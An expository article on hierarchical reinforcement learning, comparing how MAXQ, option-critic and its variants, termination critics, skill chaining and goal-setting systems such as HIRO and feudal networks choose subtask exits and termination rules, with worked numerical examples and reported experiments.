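In practice, Dietterich used a cruder rule that gave a pseudo-reward of 0 to exits that achieve the subtask's purpose and a large fixed penalty, such as −100, to all others. This worked very well on the problems in the paper, but it only keeps an agent away from exits that the designer has marked as failures. It doesn't distinguish between the two doors in the example, because both count as successes.

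Marking the exits is error-prone too. Dietterich describes a maze with two rooms in which the robot has to get from the left room to a goal in the right one. A designer might define the right-hand subtask to succeed when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room, much as in the left-hand room. But a door is closer than the goal from most cells, so the robot goes back into the left room, whose subtask sends it through the door again, and it loops forever. In a larger maze, the policy for leaving a hallway would always be to step back into the room the agent had just left, unless the designer required it to reach a different intersection. Parr and Russell's machines avoid this fault because their learning algorithm evaluates each choice by its effect on the whole task, and stepping back doesn't help complete that task.

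The levels above a subtask must also not count its pseudo-rewards. With boxes in the way and a pseudo-reward of −8 on the left exit, the trip through the left door actually loses 13 points. If the top level included the pseudo-reward, it would estimate a loss of 21 and might choose another route that loses 15. Dietterich's program therefore learns two completion values for each choice. It uses the one that includes the pseudo-reward to choose moves inside the subtask, and the levels above use the one that leaves it out.

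### What the designer gets in return

Dietterich acknowledged that recursively optimal policies can be much worse than hierarchically optimal ones, but accepted them so that subtasks could be reused. If the behaviour for a subtask is learned without regard to anything beyond the door, it does not depend on where the goal is. The same behaviour can then be reused for every goal position, though it will work better for some than for others. Klissarov and colleagues compare this kind of trade-off to writing software in a high-level language, which makes programs quicker to write but slower to run.

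The subtask can also drop the goal's position from its inputs. Leaving out parts of the state is called *state abstraction*, and MAXQ depends on it heavily. In the taxi problem, a learner with one level must store 3,000 values, one for each of six actions in 500 states. Without state abstraction, MAXQ must store 14,000, because the subtasks keep separate tables.

The agent could learn the exit values instead of relying on the designer's guesses. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, replaces each guess with the value that the solution assigns to that exit, and repeats. In the two-door example, the robot would go left in the first round. The program would then calculate exit values of −10 and −2, and the robot would go right in the second. The method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the subtasks repeatedly may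 take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

Dietterich suggests a less demanding variant that updates the pseudo-rewards during learning, each time a subtask ends. If the subtask's state doesn't include the goal's position, though, this variant can learn only an average value for each exit. Suppose the goal is in its old and new positions equally often. Both doors then have an average exit value of −6, so the robot always takes the left door, which is nearer, and its trips average 9 steps. A robot that took account of the goal's position would average 6 steps.

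### Counting what happens after the exit

Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, aimed for hierarchical optimality without giving up state abstraction. Their method adds a third part to the value of a choice, which Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, write as

Q = Qr + Qc + Qe

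Qr is the reward while the chosen action runs, Qc is the reward from then until the subtask ends, and Qe, the *exit value*, is the reward after that. For the robot's first step, the three parts are −1, −2 and −10 towards the left door, and −1, −4 and −2 towards the right door. The totals are −13 and −7, so the robot chooses the right door without any pseudo-reward.

Andre and Russell found that their agents learned better policies faster on two variants of the taxi problem and could transfer skills from one problem to another. Hierarchical optimality therefore doesn't rule out reuse and state abstraction, although it makes both harder because of the exit value, Qe. When a taxi turns at a junction, Qe includes the reward for delivering the current passenger and all later ones, so it can depend on almost every variable in the problem.

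Marthi and colleagues avoid storing the exit value. The subtask learns the probability that each choice leads to each exit state, and the program supplies the parent's values for those states whenever the parent calls the subtask. In the two-door example, the top level already has the −10 and −2 to pass down, so the subtask has to learn only which door each choice leads to. When the goal moves, the subtask receives new exit values, but it may also have to relearn some of the probabilities because they depend on its later choices.

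A subtask can often ignore some of these values. If every choice leads to the same exit state, the exit value adds the same amount to all of them and can't affect which is best. This is true of driving to a given square, unless the state includes fuel and different routes leave different amounts of it. More generally, the subtask has to consider only the variables that its choices affect and that its parent's values depend on. Marthi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who owns shares but can ignore the stock market when deciding where to turn.

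In some subtasks, the agent can ignore little of the state. In one of Marthi and colleagues' variants of the taxi problem, driving onto a cliff square brings a large penalty and ends the episode. The choice between a stingy passenger in the plains and a generous one in the mountains then depends on all the future reward that a fall would cut off. Marthi and colleagues handle this by tracking the taxi's position and whether it has fallen. When they added tolls that depended on constantly changing traffic, they could not find an exact, compact way to represent the exit probabilities.

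How much an agent loses by ignoring exit values depends on the task. On a six-by-six grid with two passengers, Marthi and colleagues found that a recursively optimal learner did only slightly worse than the alternatives. It too readily took generous passengers to remote places, which left the taxi badly placed for the next job.

*Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning* (Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, 2008) gives an example with a much larger loss. A vehicle with 5 units of fuel starts in the left of two rooms and can refuel only there. The penalties for an empty tank come in the right-hand room, so they don't count towards the subtask of leaving the left room, and the vehicle takes the lower door without refuelling. The total reward is −50, whereas refuelling first and leaving by the upper door gives 3.

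In Schultink and colleagues' remedy, the parent gives the subtask a subsidy that depends on its exit state, and the program deducts that amount from the parent's reward. (Some proposals for making an agent indifferent to shutdown also rely on compensation.) The subtask needs no other information about the rest of the hierarchy. Schultink and colleagues support the method with experiments but have no proof that it always leads to hierarchically optimal behaviour.

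### Reward-respecting subtasks

A subtask can also go wrong by ignoring the task's reward on the way to the exit. Designers often define a skill as the shortest path to a doorway, subtracting 1 point per step regardless of the task's actual reward. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested such a skill in a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. Reaching the goal in the second room gives 1 point, each step through a field in the first room loses 1 point, and other steps give 0. The shortest path to the hallway crosses the field, so the skill loses points on the way.

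"Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" proposes subtasks that keep the real reward along the way and add a *stopping value* based on the estimated value of the state where the option stops. The resulting option goes around the field of negative reward. A planner then used a model of each option, which predicts the reward the option collects and where it ends. Adding the reward-respecting option to single moves made planning much faster, while adding the shortest-path option made it slower.

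This resembles adding an exit value, except that the stopping value deliberately differs from the main task's estimate. If the two were equal, the subtask would be little more than a copy of the main task, and the agent would probably gain nothing from solving it separately. Sutton and colleagues therefore use

z(s) = v(s) + (w⁺ − w)x(s)

Here v(s) is the estimated value of state s on the main task, and x(s) measures some feature of the state, such as being in the hallway. The feature's current weight in that estimate is w, and w⁺ is one of the highest weights it takes over time. The agent thus learns a skill for reaching the hallway in preparation for times when the hallway is valuable. The paper's comparison with the option-critic, which learns stopping rules from the task reward without such a bonus, supports this choice. In a four-room grid, the option-critic rarely produced four distinct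 and useful options.

The bonus can also be too large. With a discount factor of 0.99, arriving one step sooner gains about 1 per cent of the stopping value. This is 0.01 points when w⁺ is 1, but about 1 point when w⁺ is 100, which equals the penalty for a step through the field. The learned option goes round the field when w⁺ is 1, but takes the shortest path through it when w⁺ is 100, despite the penalty.

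In the four-room grid, where moves went in the intended direction only two thirds of the time, planning was again faster with reward-respecting options than with shortest-path ones. Planning with single moves alone was slower at first but finished slightly ahead, though the difference may not be significant. All of these tests used small grids and measured how quickly a planner's estimates improved, so they don't directly measure how often agents choose bad exits. Reward-respecting options also depend on the task's reward, so if the field moves, the agent has to learn a new route, while a shortest-path skill stays the same.

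### Removing the choice of exit

The simplest fix is to give each subtask only one exit. Dietterich remarks that earlier researchers had not noticed the problem with recursive optimality because each of their subtasks had a single terminal state. In the two-door example, the designer can replace "leave the room" with "leave by the left door" and "leave by the right door". The top level then compares −13 with −7 and chooses the right door. If the goal moves, both skills are still usable and only the top level must relearn.

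Fixing the exits this way requires a separate subtask for each one, which becomes burdensome when there are many. A single door can also correspond to several exit states, as in the fuel example. A designer could also let the upper level choose single moves, so that it can bypass a bad subtask. According to Dietterich, the options method then converges to the best overall policy, but the options may no longer speed up learning and may even slow it down.

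*Skill chaining*, which Konidaris and Barto (2009) introduced in *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, sets exits by working backwards from the goal. The first option ends at the goal. The agent tries it from various states and trains a classifier to predict the states where it will succeed, which become the option's start set. The second option must end in that start set, the third in the second's start set, and so on back to where the agent begins. Each option learns from the task's reward plus a bonus for reaching its target, so it gets no bonus for stopping where the next option can't start.

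This rules out dead ends but doesn't rank the remaining exits. If the option for walking to the goal works from both doors, both are in its start set and earn the same bonus, so the option for leaving the room will still go left.

Konidaris and Barto tested skill chaining in Pinball, where an agent steers a ball past obstacles into a hole. The agent gains 10,000 points for reaching the hole and loses 5 for each push and 1 for each step without a push. On the first of two layouts, agents with skill chaining did significantly better by the fiftieth episode than agents without options, averaged over 100 runs. Agents given already learned options did well from the start, so the benefit came from the options themselves rather than from learning them. Konidaris and Barto attribute it mainly to each option having a simpler value function to learn, and they expect no benefit in tasks where one simple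 value function is enough. Pinball is therefore weak evidence that skill chaining leads to better exits. *Option Discovery using Deep Skill Chaining* (Bagaria and Konidaris, 2020) extended the method to deep neural networks.

In skill chaining, the designer specifies only the final target, and a classifier determines the other exits. If the classifier wrongly includes a state in one option's start set, the previous option can end there and leave the agent stuck. In Pinball, Konidaris and Barto reduced this risk by limiting each start set to points close to those from which the option had already succeeded.

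## Options that learn when to stop

An agent can drop an option early whenever choosing again is worth more than continuing. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved that, under certain conditions, this never lowers the agent's expected return.

To see why this works, suppose that in some state continuing the current option is worth 5.0 and choosing again is worth 5.2. Consider an agent that interrupts its current option in such a state but lets every later option run to its end. If it never reaches such a state, it behaves as before. If it does, its expected return from there is 5.2 instead of 5.0. Interrupting one option therefore can't lower the expected return from any starting state. Repeating the argument for each later option shows, in the limit, that the same is true of an agent that interrupts whenever choosing again is worth more. Its expected return is strictly higher from any state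 where it has some chance of interrupting.

In one of their examples, an agent crosses an open plane in small steps and loses 1 point per step. Each of its seven options heads straight for a landmark. The best route that follows every option all the way to its landmark takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent turns towards the next landmark early, which shortens the trip to 474 steps. The best possible route takes 425. In another example, a mass has to travel from position 0 to position 2, but the only option available at the start brings it to rest at position 1. The trip takes over 200 steps if the agent follows that option to the end, and 121 if it interrupts the option on the way.

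The proof requires exact values and an upper level whose way of choosing stays fixed. An agent that is still learning has neither.

In the extreme case, the agent switches options at every step. Sutton and colleagues point out that the options can still be useful, because planning with them may be what produced good values quickly. Interruption leaves the stored options intact for planning, whereas training β on the reward changes them.

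### Learning β from the reward

Bacon, Harb and Precup's *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) describes a system that learns the options' termination functions together with their policies and the upper level's choices, all from the task's reward. The designer decides only how many options there are. The "critic" estimates values, which the other parts of the program use to improve.

The update for β follows from the value on arrival, U. Let A(s′, o) stand for Q(s′, o) − V(s′), the *advantage* of continuing with option o over choosing again. Then

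U(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − β(s′, o) A(s′, o)

A small increase in β changes U by −A times that increase, so it helps when A is negative and hurts when A is positive. Bacon and colleagues proved that the effect on the whole return is a weighted sum of these local effects, in which a state counts for more if the agent enters it often, and early, while running o. After each step, the program adjusts the parameters ϑ that determine β:

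ϑ ← ϑ − α (∂β/∂ϑ) A(s′, o)

Here α is the learning rate and ∂β/∂ϑ measures how strongly β changes with the parameters. The update is a gradual form of interruption, because when another choice is worth more in a state, the running option becomes a little more likely to stop there next time.

V(s′) includes the reward expected after the exit, so training an option this way also favors leaving a room by the right door, without any pseudo-reward.

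Bacon and colleagues tested the system in a grid of four rooms where a third of moves went the wrong way. After 1,000 episodes they moved the goal. Averaged over 350 runs, agents with options recovered faster than two kinds of agent without them. The options were more likely to stop near doorways, although nobody had marked the doorways as subgoals. With eight options, the system also beat an established single-level learner in three of four Atari games. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) builds on the update for neural networks that send each input to a few of many specialised parts.

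### Why options shrink to single steps

The sign of the advantage depends on how the upper level chooses options. If it always picks the option with the highest value, V(s) is the maximum of Q(s, o) over all options. The running option's value can't exceed this maximum, so its advantage is never positive. If the running option is the best, its advantage is 0 and the update doesn't change β. Otherwise, its advantage is negative and the update raises β. The update therefore never lowers β.

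Suppose again that the running option is worth 5.0 and the best alternative 5.2, so that A = −0.2. Let β be given by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps a number between 0 and 1, and let its current value be 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.25, one update raises β by about 0.003. Training can repeat this small change many thousands of times and never reverses it. Even the best option in a state can have its β raised, because value estimates fluctuate during learning and a worse option will sometimes look better. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, name this noise as one reason why options tend to collapse into single actions late in training. In Atari games, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, found that the average probability of stopping quickly rose to 100 per cent when nothing opposed it.

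The algorithm is doing what its objective rewards, because the formula for U doesn't penalise stopping. If the running option is still the best, the upper level picks it again, and if it isn't, the agent gains by changing. With correct values and a greedy upper level, stopping at every step therefore earns at least as much as any other stopping rule. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) gives a more general reason, which Bacon and colleagues had also noted. Single actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally, so an agent that maximises return doesn't need options.

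This is a mild specification problem. The designer wants skills that last, because they are easier to reuse, plan with and understand, but the return measures only performance on the current task. The reward may describe that task correctly and still have no term for the quality of the options. An agent whose options have collapsed can still perform well, unlike the pendulum agents that learned to fail as early as possible, so a designer who looks only at the score may not notice that the benefits of the hierarchy have been lost.

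In deeper hierarchies, the pressure to stop early spreads upwards. Riemer and colleagues extended the update to any number of levels, in a design where a higher option can end only after all the options below it have ended. The change to a higher option's β is multiplied by the probability that every option below it stops. If two lower levels each stop with probability 0.1, the top option's β changes at a hundredth of the usual rate. As the lower options shrink towards single steps, this factor approaches 1, and the top option's β receives the full update.

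### Options that never stop

An upper level that sometimes explores can produce the opposite failure. V(s) is then an average over the options it might pick, so the best option can be worth more than V(s). For example, suppose four options are worth 5.2, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.0, and the upper level picks the best one 90 per cent of the time and any of the four at random otherwise. V(s) is about 5.185, so the best option has an advantage of +0.015, and the update lowers its β. If the same option appears to be the best in every state, its β falls in all of them.

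Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020) may have seen a case of this in *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options*. A version of option-critic learned four options in their four-room grid, and one of them had no region in which it stopped. They assume positive advantages were the cause but did not test this separately. The problem did not appear in a version with several improvements, including a bonus for choosing less familiar options, which they suggest may have prevented it.

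In principle the failure can correct itself, because β rises again in any state where another option has a higher value than the running one. But the agent has to learn the other options' values, and it has few chances to do so while one option runs for the whole episode.

### Charging for a switch

Bacon and colleagues had already seen options shrink in their Atari experiments. To counter this, they added 0.01 to the advantage in the update for β, so that an option close to the best would tend to continue. Harb and colleagues justified this correction. They argue that choosing an option may take a lot of computation while following one takes little, so an agent with limited resources should incur a *deliberation cost*, η, each time an option ends. The update then uses A + η in place of A.

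When the running option is valued at 5.0, the best alternative at 5.2, and the deliberation cost η is 0.3, A + η is −0.2 + 0.3, or +0.1. The update therefore lowers β and the option keeps running, which loses 0.2 in task reward. The agent is right to continue if choosing again really uses computation worth 0.3 points, but not if the designer picked that number only to make options last longer.

The penalty η favours long options because they spread it over more steps. For an option that continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. At γ = 0.99, this is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.06η for one with κ = 0.95.

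Harb and colleagues looked at what the options did in Amidar, an Atari game played on a grid of corridors. Without a cost, the agent changed options constantly. With one, it kept the same option along whole stretches of corridor and stopped it at certain intersections, where it had a real decision to make. Scores also improved, up to a point:

| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
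|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

Scores in all four games peak at a penalty of 0.02, and Breakout's score falls below its starting point at 0.03. These agents counted only the penalty for the current stop. A second version, which also counted the penalties for later stops, had far more erratic scores. In Asterix it scored 700 at a penalty of 0.01, 8,700 at 0.025 and 2,450 at 0.03.

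The right cost also depends on the scale of the rewards, as Harb and colleagues acknowledge. If a designer divides every reward by ten, the two options in the example are worth 0.50 and 0.52, and a cost of 0.3 would keep even an option worth 0.25 running. If the designer instead multiplies every reward by ten, the gap between the options grows to 2.0, and the same cost is too small to keep the option running.

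If the deliberation cost η is too high, options rarely terminate instead of terminating at every step. When the values of all the options are within 0.3 of each other in every state, A + η is positive for all of them and every β falls towards 0, so whichever option the agent starts with runs to the end of the episode. This is consistent with the four rooms experiments of Harutyunyan and colleagues, in which the termination functions of options trained with a deliberation cost tended to settle at either 0 or 1 in every state.

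### Rewarding the place where an option ends

Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that β should learn from its own objective rather than from the task's reward. In their *termination critic*, the options' policies still maximise reward, but β is trained to make the state where the option ends predictable. They measure this by the entropy of the end states, pooled over all the states where the option might start. The entropy is 0 for an option that always ends in the same doorway, and 2 bits for one that is equally likely to end in any of four places.

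To reduce the entropy, the program learns a model of where each option ends. Suppose an option ends at a doorway in 80 per cent of runs and at one cell in the middle of the room in 5 per cent. If it continues from the middle cell, it will probably end at the doorway, the more common ending, so the program lowers β at that cell. Continuing from the doorway would lead to a less common ending, so the program raises β there. A second term adjusts for the state in which the option started.

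Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the termination critic with option-critic plus a deliberation cost in a four-room maze. The goal moved among eight positions, and only the upper level could see where it was. The termination critic's options mostly stopped in small, compact regions, and its agents learned faster on average across all the settings tested. They also measured how much each set of options sped up planning for every possible goal, and found that options with more predictable endings generally helped more. The options trained with a deliberation cost were only slightly better than single moves, presumably because so many had collapsed. These planning results are more relevant than a score on one task because the reasons for wanting lasting options are reuse and planning.

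Predictability is only a proxy for usefulness. An option that always ends in the same state gets a perfect score, even if that state is a dead end, and training tends to settle on whichever state the option visits most. An option that never ends also gets a perfect score, because the probabilities in the entropy formula are all 0, which makes the entropy 0. The algorithm did not find this solution in the experiments, but Harutyunyan and colleagues describe a general guarantee that options will end as an open problem, so designers who use this objective to stop options from ending too soon could still get options that never end.

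Another weakness is that the termination critic scores each option separately, so four options that all end in the same doorway are as good as four that end in different ones. Kanagawa and Kaneko address this with an objective they call *infomax*, the mutual information between the option and the state where it ends, given the state where it started:

I = H(end | start) − H(end | start, option)

H is entropy again. The first term is large if the agent ends up in many different places, and the second is small if each option reliably leads to one of them. If four equally common options all end at the same doorway, both terms are 0 and so is I. If each option ends at its own doorway, the first term is 2 bits, the second is 0, and I is 2 bits.

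The program trains a classifier to predict which option was running, given only the start and end states, so it doesn't have to model the end states directly. The termination probability β then rises in states where stopping would have made the option easier to identify than it was from the actual end state.

Kanagawa and Kaneko built their test to reward exploration. Two nearby goals were worth 1 point each and a distant one was worth 2. Over ten trials, agents with infomax options found the distant goal most of the time, option-critic agents found it occasionally, and agents without options ended up at a nearby goal in every trial. One option-critic baseline had all the other improvements used in the infomax agents, so its stopping objective probably explains why it did worse. But options that end in distinct places are only useful if the task requires the agent to go to different places,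 as this one did.

### A charge that depends on the alternatives

A fixed cost makes an option continue whether it is slightly ahead of its rivals or slightly behind. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, propose charging only for the first kind of stop. Their target for the cost is the lead of the running option over its best rival, or 0 if it has no lead:

cost = max(0, Q(s, o) − highest Q(s, o′) among the other options)

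If the running option is worth 5.2 and its best rival 5.0, stopping has an opportunity cost of 0.2. If the values are reversed, the opportunity cost is zero and the agent switches. When the upper level is greedy and the running option is the best, stopping and continuing give the same return, because the upper level would choose the same option again. The opportunity cost breaks this tie in favour of continuing.

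Ammoura and colleagues show why the cost can't be learned from the return like everything else. If the agent's behaviour stays the same, a cost can only reduce the return, so the cost that maximises the return is 0. They therefore train the cost separately to match the gap between the estimated values, and they block this training from changing the values themselves.

The stopping rules differ most clearly when an option is slightly ahead or slightly behind. In the table, the upper level is greedy and the deliberation cost is 0.3.

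| β learns from | Running option 5.0, best rival 5.2 | Running option 5.2, best rival 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Return alone | β rises | β stays the same |
| Return with a fixed deliberation cost | β falls, at a loss of 0.2 | β falls |
| Return with an opportunity cost | β rises | β falls |
| Predictable endings | values play no part | values play no part |
| Infomax | values play no part | values play no part |

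Ammoura and colleagues tested the opportunity cost with ten random seeds per method. In a four-room grid, agents using it needed 19 steps to reach the goal and changed or renewed their option every 3 steps on average. Plain option-critic needed 27 steps, with options that lasted 1.5 steps. A third design, in which the opportunity cost shrinks as an option gets older, produced options that lasted 27 steps, but its agents needed 69 steps to reach the goal, which shows that making options last longer can make an agent much worse.

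They also tested the agents on Pinball, the ball game used to test skill chaining, and moved the hole after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, agents with the opportunity cost succeeded 52 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation across seeds of 27.4 points. Agents with a fixed cost succeeded 18 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 38.2 points. With ten runs of ten episodes, those fixed-cost figures are possible only if one run succeeded every time, another succeeded eight times, and the other eight never did. The opportunity cost therefore probably helps after a change of goal, but the size of the gap could easily change with ten more seeds. Over all 250 episodes after the move, the gap was smaller, with success rates of 97 per cent for the opportunity cost and 88 per cent for the fixed cost.

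The method relies on the critic to rank the options correctly. After the environment changes, the learned cost may reflect old values for a while and keep the agent in an option that is no longer useful. Ammoura and colleagues leave open whether the costs and values, which depend on each other, always converge.

### What learned stopping contributes

All these repairs assume that a good stopping rule is worth having. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) asked whether the stopping rule that option-critic learns from the return contributes to its performance. They analysed the rule that the update moves towards, which continues an option only if its value is strictly above V(s).

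The first result covers an agent whose upper level and stopping test use the same value estimates, with V(s) equal to the highest of them. No option's value can be strictly above the highest, so the test stops the running option at every step. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if β were fixed at 1 instead of learned.

The second result is that the stopping test can block the upper level's exploration. Many learning algorithms add a bonus to the value of anything they have rarely tried, so that they try it again. The problem can arise when the upper level's choices include this bonus but the stopping test uses value estimates without it. Liu and Jing construct a small example with one state and two options. The good option gives 1 point with probability ¾ and otherwise nothing, and the bad one always gives ½. Each option contains two equivalent actions, and the agent tries every action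 once, finishing with the bad option.

With probability 1/16, both trials of the good option give no reward, leaving its estimated value at 0 while the bad option's is ½. The bonus for the good option grows until the upper level proposes switching to it. But the stopping test compares the estimated values, ½ for continuing and 0 for switching, so the bad option continues. The good option never gets another trial, so its estimate never improves, and the agent forgoes a quarter of a point per step forever.

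*Regret* is the expected reward lost compared with always making the best choice. In this example, the learned rule's regret after T steps is at least (T − 2)/64, which grows in proportion to time. An agent that stops at every step has a regret of at most 64 ln T + 2.2, which grows ever more slowly. The two bounds cross at about 44,000 steps, and from then on the learned rule is certain to be worse. Making the agent choose again at the start of each episode doesn't remove the problem in general. Liu and Jing give a two-step task in which the first step always forces the agent into the bad option, and the same problem then occurs at the second step.

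This is consistent with the interruption theorem, because Sutton and colleagues assumed exact values and a fixed upper level. Here, bad luck makes the agent's value estimate too low, and the agent then avoids the experience that would correct it.

Blocking exploration can also help. If one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, an agent using the learned rule stays with the good option after the initial trials and loses 2 points in total. An agent that stops at every step keeps retrying the bad option and has lost 3 points by step 11. The theorem therefore applies to the worst case and does not rank the two rules in every task.

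Liu and Jing ran their experiments on the four-room grid from the original option-critic work, with the goal in a doorway and 350 seeds per condition. They compared learned stopping with β fixed at 1 in five versions of the grid, which differed in how often moves went astray. With two options, agents with learned stopping took 12 to 24 per cent fewer steps in all five. With four options, the difference was 5 per cent or less either way. With eight, learned stopping was worse in all five, by 11 to 37 per cent. This fits the theory, since an upper level with eight options has more to explore, so a test that blocks exploration does more harm.

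Those figures come from the last 100 episodes of training, when the agents were still exploring. In a second comparison, every step cost 1 point, and Liu and Jing froze the trained agents and calculated exactly how many steps they would need, up to a limit of 1,000:

| Number of options | Learned stopping | Stopping at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
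| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

The two curves are nearly identical, and none of the differences between them is statistically significant. Adding options makes the agents about eight times faster even when no option lasts more than one step, so the length of the options can't be the reason.

Liu and Jing trace the improvement to a defect in how the options choose their actions. Under the original settings, each option's policy reacts so strongly to early experience that a slight advantage of about 0.03 for one action gives it a probability of over 99.9 per cent. The option then hardly ever tries anything else in that state, so it can't discover a mistake. They call this *policy necrosis*. In one version of the grid, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59 per cent of states, however many options there were. But different options got stuck in different states, so extra options served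 as backups, and the share of states in which every option was stuck fell from 59 per cent with one option to 4 per cent with eight.

If this explanation is right, agents that explore enough should not need extra options. Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes in the original grid, then made half of them take a random action 10 per cent of the time for the rest of training. They switched the randomness off for the test. Agents with a single option improved from 307 steps to 55, and all 350 seeds benefited. With eight options, agents needed 60 steps if they had trained with the random actions and 56 if they had not, so one option with the added exploration worked about as well as eight without it.

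Liu and Jing conclude that learned termination is not a source of performance, and in their abstract they go further and say it contributes nothing. The stronger claim doesn't fit the advantage of up to 24 per cent that learned termination had with two options. The results better support the claim that its effect is unreliable and can help or hurt. Most of the results also come from one small grid. In two continuous versions with neural networks, the effect had no consistent direction, and with eight options the uncertainty was too wide to tell whether learned termination helped or hurt.

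The tests also measured how fast an agent reaches one fixed goal. They did not measure planning, reuse on new tasks or the amount of computation, which are the main reasons for wanting options that last. The proofs also do not apply to a β that learns from something other than the plain return. Liu and Jing regard the deliberation cost and the termination critic as stopgaps, but leave for future work whether either can be shown to help.

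The Atari scores suggest that lasting options can help when the objective encourages them. Without a deliberation cost, the options of Harb and colleagues soon stopped at every step, so the first row of their table approximates a test with β fixed at 1. In Hero, that agent scored 2,625, compared with 20,100 with a deliberation cost of 0.02. Part of such a gain might come from a side effect on exploration. The Pinball results leave a similar doubt, because Ammoura and colleagues compared different penalties for stopping but did not include an agent that stops at every step.

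## Goals that one level sets for another

An option that learns only from the task's reward has little to learn from until the agent earns some. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced HIRO, reports that several versions of option-critic were tried on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant, and none worked reasonably. It attributes this mainly to the options having no reward except the task's, which makes it hard to learn even to walk. HIRO is one of a family of systems that give the lower level its own reward. The upper level sets a subgoal, and the lower level earns reward for reaching it, regardless of how the overall task is going.

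This second reward can also be misspecified. The lower level may pass the test for reaching a subgoal while in a state that is useless to the upper level, and the upper level may set subgoals that are impossible to reach.

### Rewarding obedience

In Dayan and Hinton's feudal maze, managers reward the level below only for obeying orders, a rule called reward hiding. If a manager orders a move east when the goal lies to the south, the lower level earns a reward for crossing the eastern border, even though the agent is now further from the goal. It earns nothing if it moves south instead, even if it reaches the goal.

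Under a second rule, information hiding, the lower level receives its own goal but not the wider goal set for its manager.

Both rules let lower levels become good at moving around before the agent has ever found the goal. In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal learner was slower than a single-level learner at first and much faster later, and the pattern was similar after the goal moved. Dayan and Hinton warn that they put little effort into tuning either learner. They attribute the slow start to actions wasted on impossible orders that managers give early on, such as a move through a barrier. An impossible order stays in force until the agent happens to cross some other border on the manager's coarse map.

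The lower level also has to learn to carry out every command it might receive, including useless ones. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that it could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it were given the wider goal. But a lower level given all the information would face a problem as large as the original one.

### Arriving in the wrong state

Suppose a wheeled robot has to turn at a doorway, and its subgoal is to get within half a metre of the doorway. The lower level loses 1 point on every step except the one on which the robot arrives. At full speed the robot arrives in 5 steps and scores −4. If it brakes, it arrives in 8 steps and scores −7. The lower level therefore learns to arrive at full speed, and control passes to the upper level as soon as the robot is within half a metre. The robot then overshoots and needs 9 more steps to finish the trip, instead of the 3 it would need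 if it had braked, so the whole trip takes 14 steps instead of 11.

This is the two-door problem again, because the lower level's reward leaves out the exit value. Liu and Jing (2026) note in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that an option can receive its parent's value as a reward on exit, whereas this exit reward can be zero for a goal-reaching subtask. The upper level observes the state in which the robot arrives, so it can learn to avoid that subgoal, but the lower level isn't rewarded for changing how the robot arrives.

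A designer could add speed to the subgoal, but the lower level could still finish with any value of a variable left out of the test. HIRO measures the lower level's distance from its goal using positions only, so arriving too fast does not reduce the reward at that moment. It also adds errors in location and posture as if they were the same kind of quantity. An ant in exactly the right place, with one coordinate of its torso's orientation off by 1, is at a distance of 1 from the goal. An upright ant that stops two units short is at a distance of 2, so the badly tilted ant receives the higher reward.

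These faults follow from the reward formula, but they could easily have gone unnoticed in HIRO's experiments. In the navigation tasks, a run counted as a success if the ant was within 5 units of the final target on the last step, whatever its posture or speed.

HIRO's lower-level reward is never positive, and in one task, Ant Gather, the episode ends if the ant falls. If the training program assigns that ending a value of 0, an ant with a distant subgoal would do best to fall over immediately, like the robot that learned to overload its motors. HIRO still scored well on Ant Gather, so this incentive, if it existed, did not dominate the ant's behavior.

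### Goals that are trivial, unreachable or useful by accident

The upper level's choice of subgoal affects when it regains control. If it chooses a state that the agent is already in, a system that returns control on arrival does so at once. The upper level then chooses again at every step, much as it does when an option's β is 1. It has no reason to do this unless it is rewarded for arrivals, as when a designer adds a bonus for each completed subgoal. If the agent can't reach the subgoal, control doesn't return unless the designer has set a limit.

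An upper level that learns from the task's reward may also choose an unreachable subgoal because trying to reach it has a useful side effect. Suppose there is an apple 3 units ahead of an ant that can barely walk. When the upper level orders the ant to a point 10 units ahead, it covers 3 units before its time runs out and collects the apple. The upper level learns that "10 units ahead" is a good order. Later, when the ant walks better, the same order takes it 6 units in the same time, and it ends up well past the apple.

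Dayan and Hinton's system can't learn such an order, because a manager updates its estimates only when every level below has carried out its orders. But this rule also prevents a manager from learning directly from an order that failed.

### Directions instead of destinations

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, removed the test for arrival. Their upper level, the Manager, converts the screen of a video game into a list of numbers, s, that summarises the situation. Its goal, g, is a direction in which those numbers should change. The lower level, the Worker, receives an intrinsic reward that depends on how well its recent movement matches the recent goals:

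r = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to c

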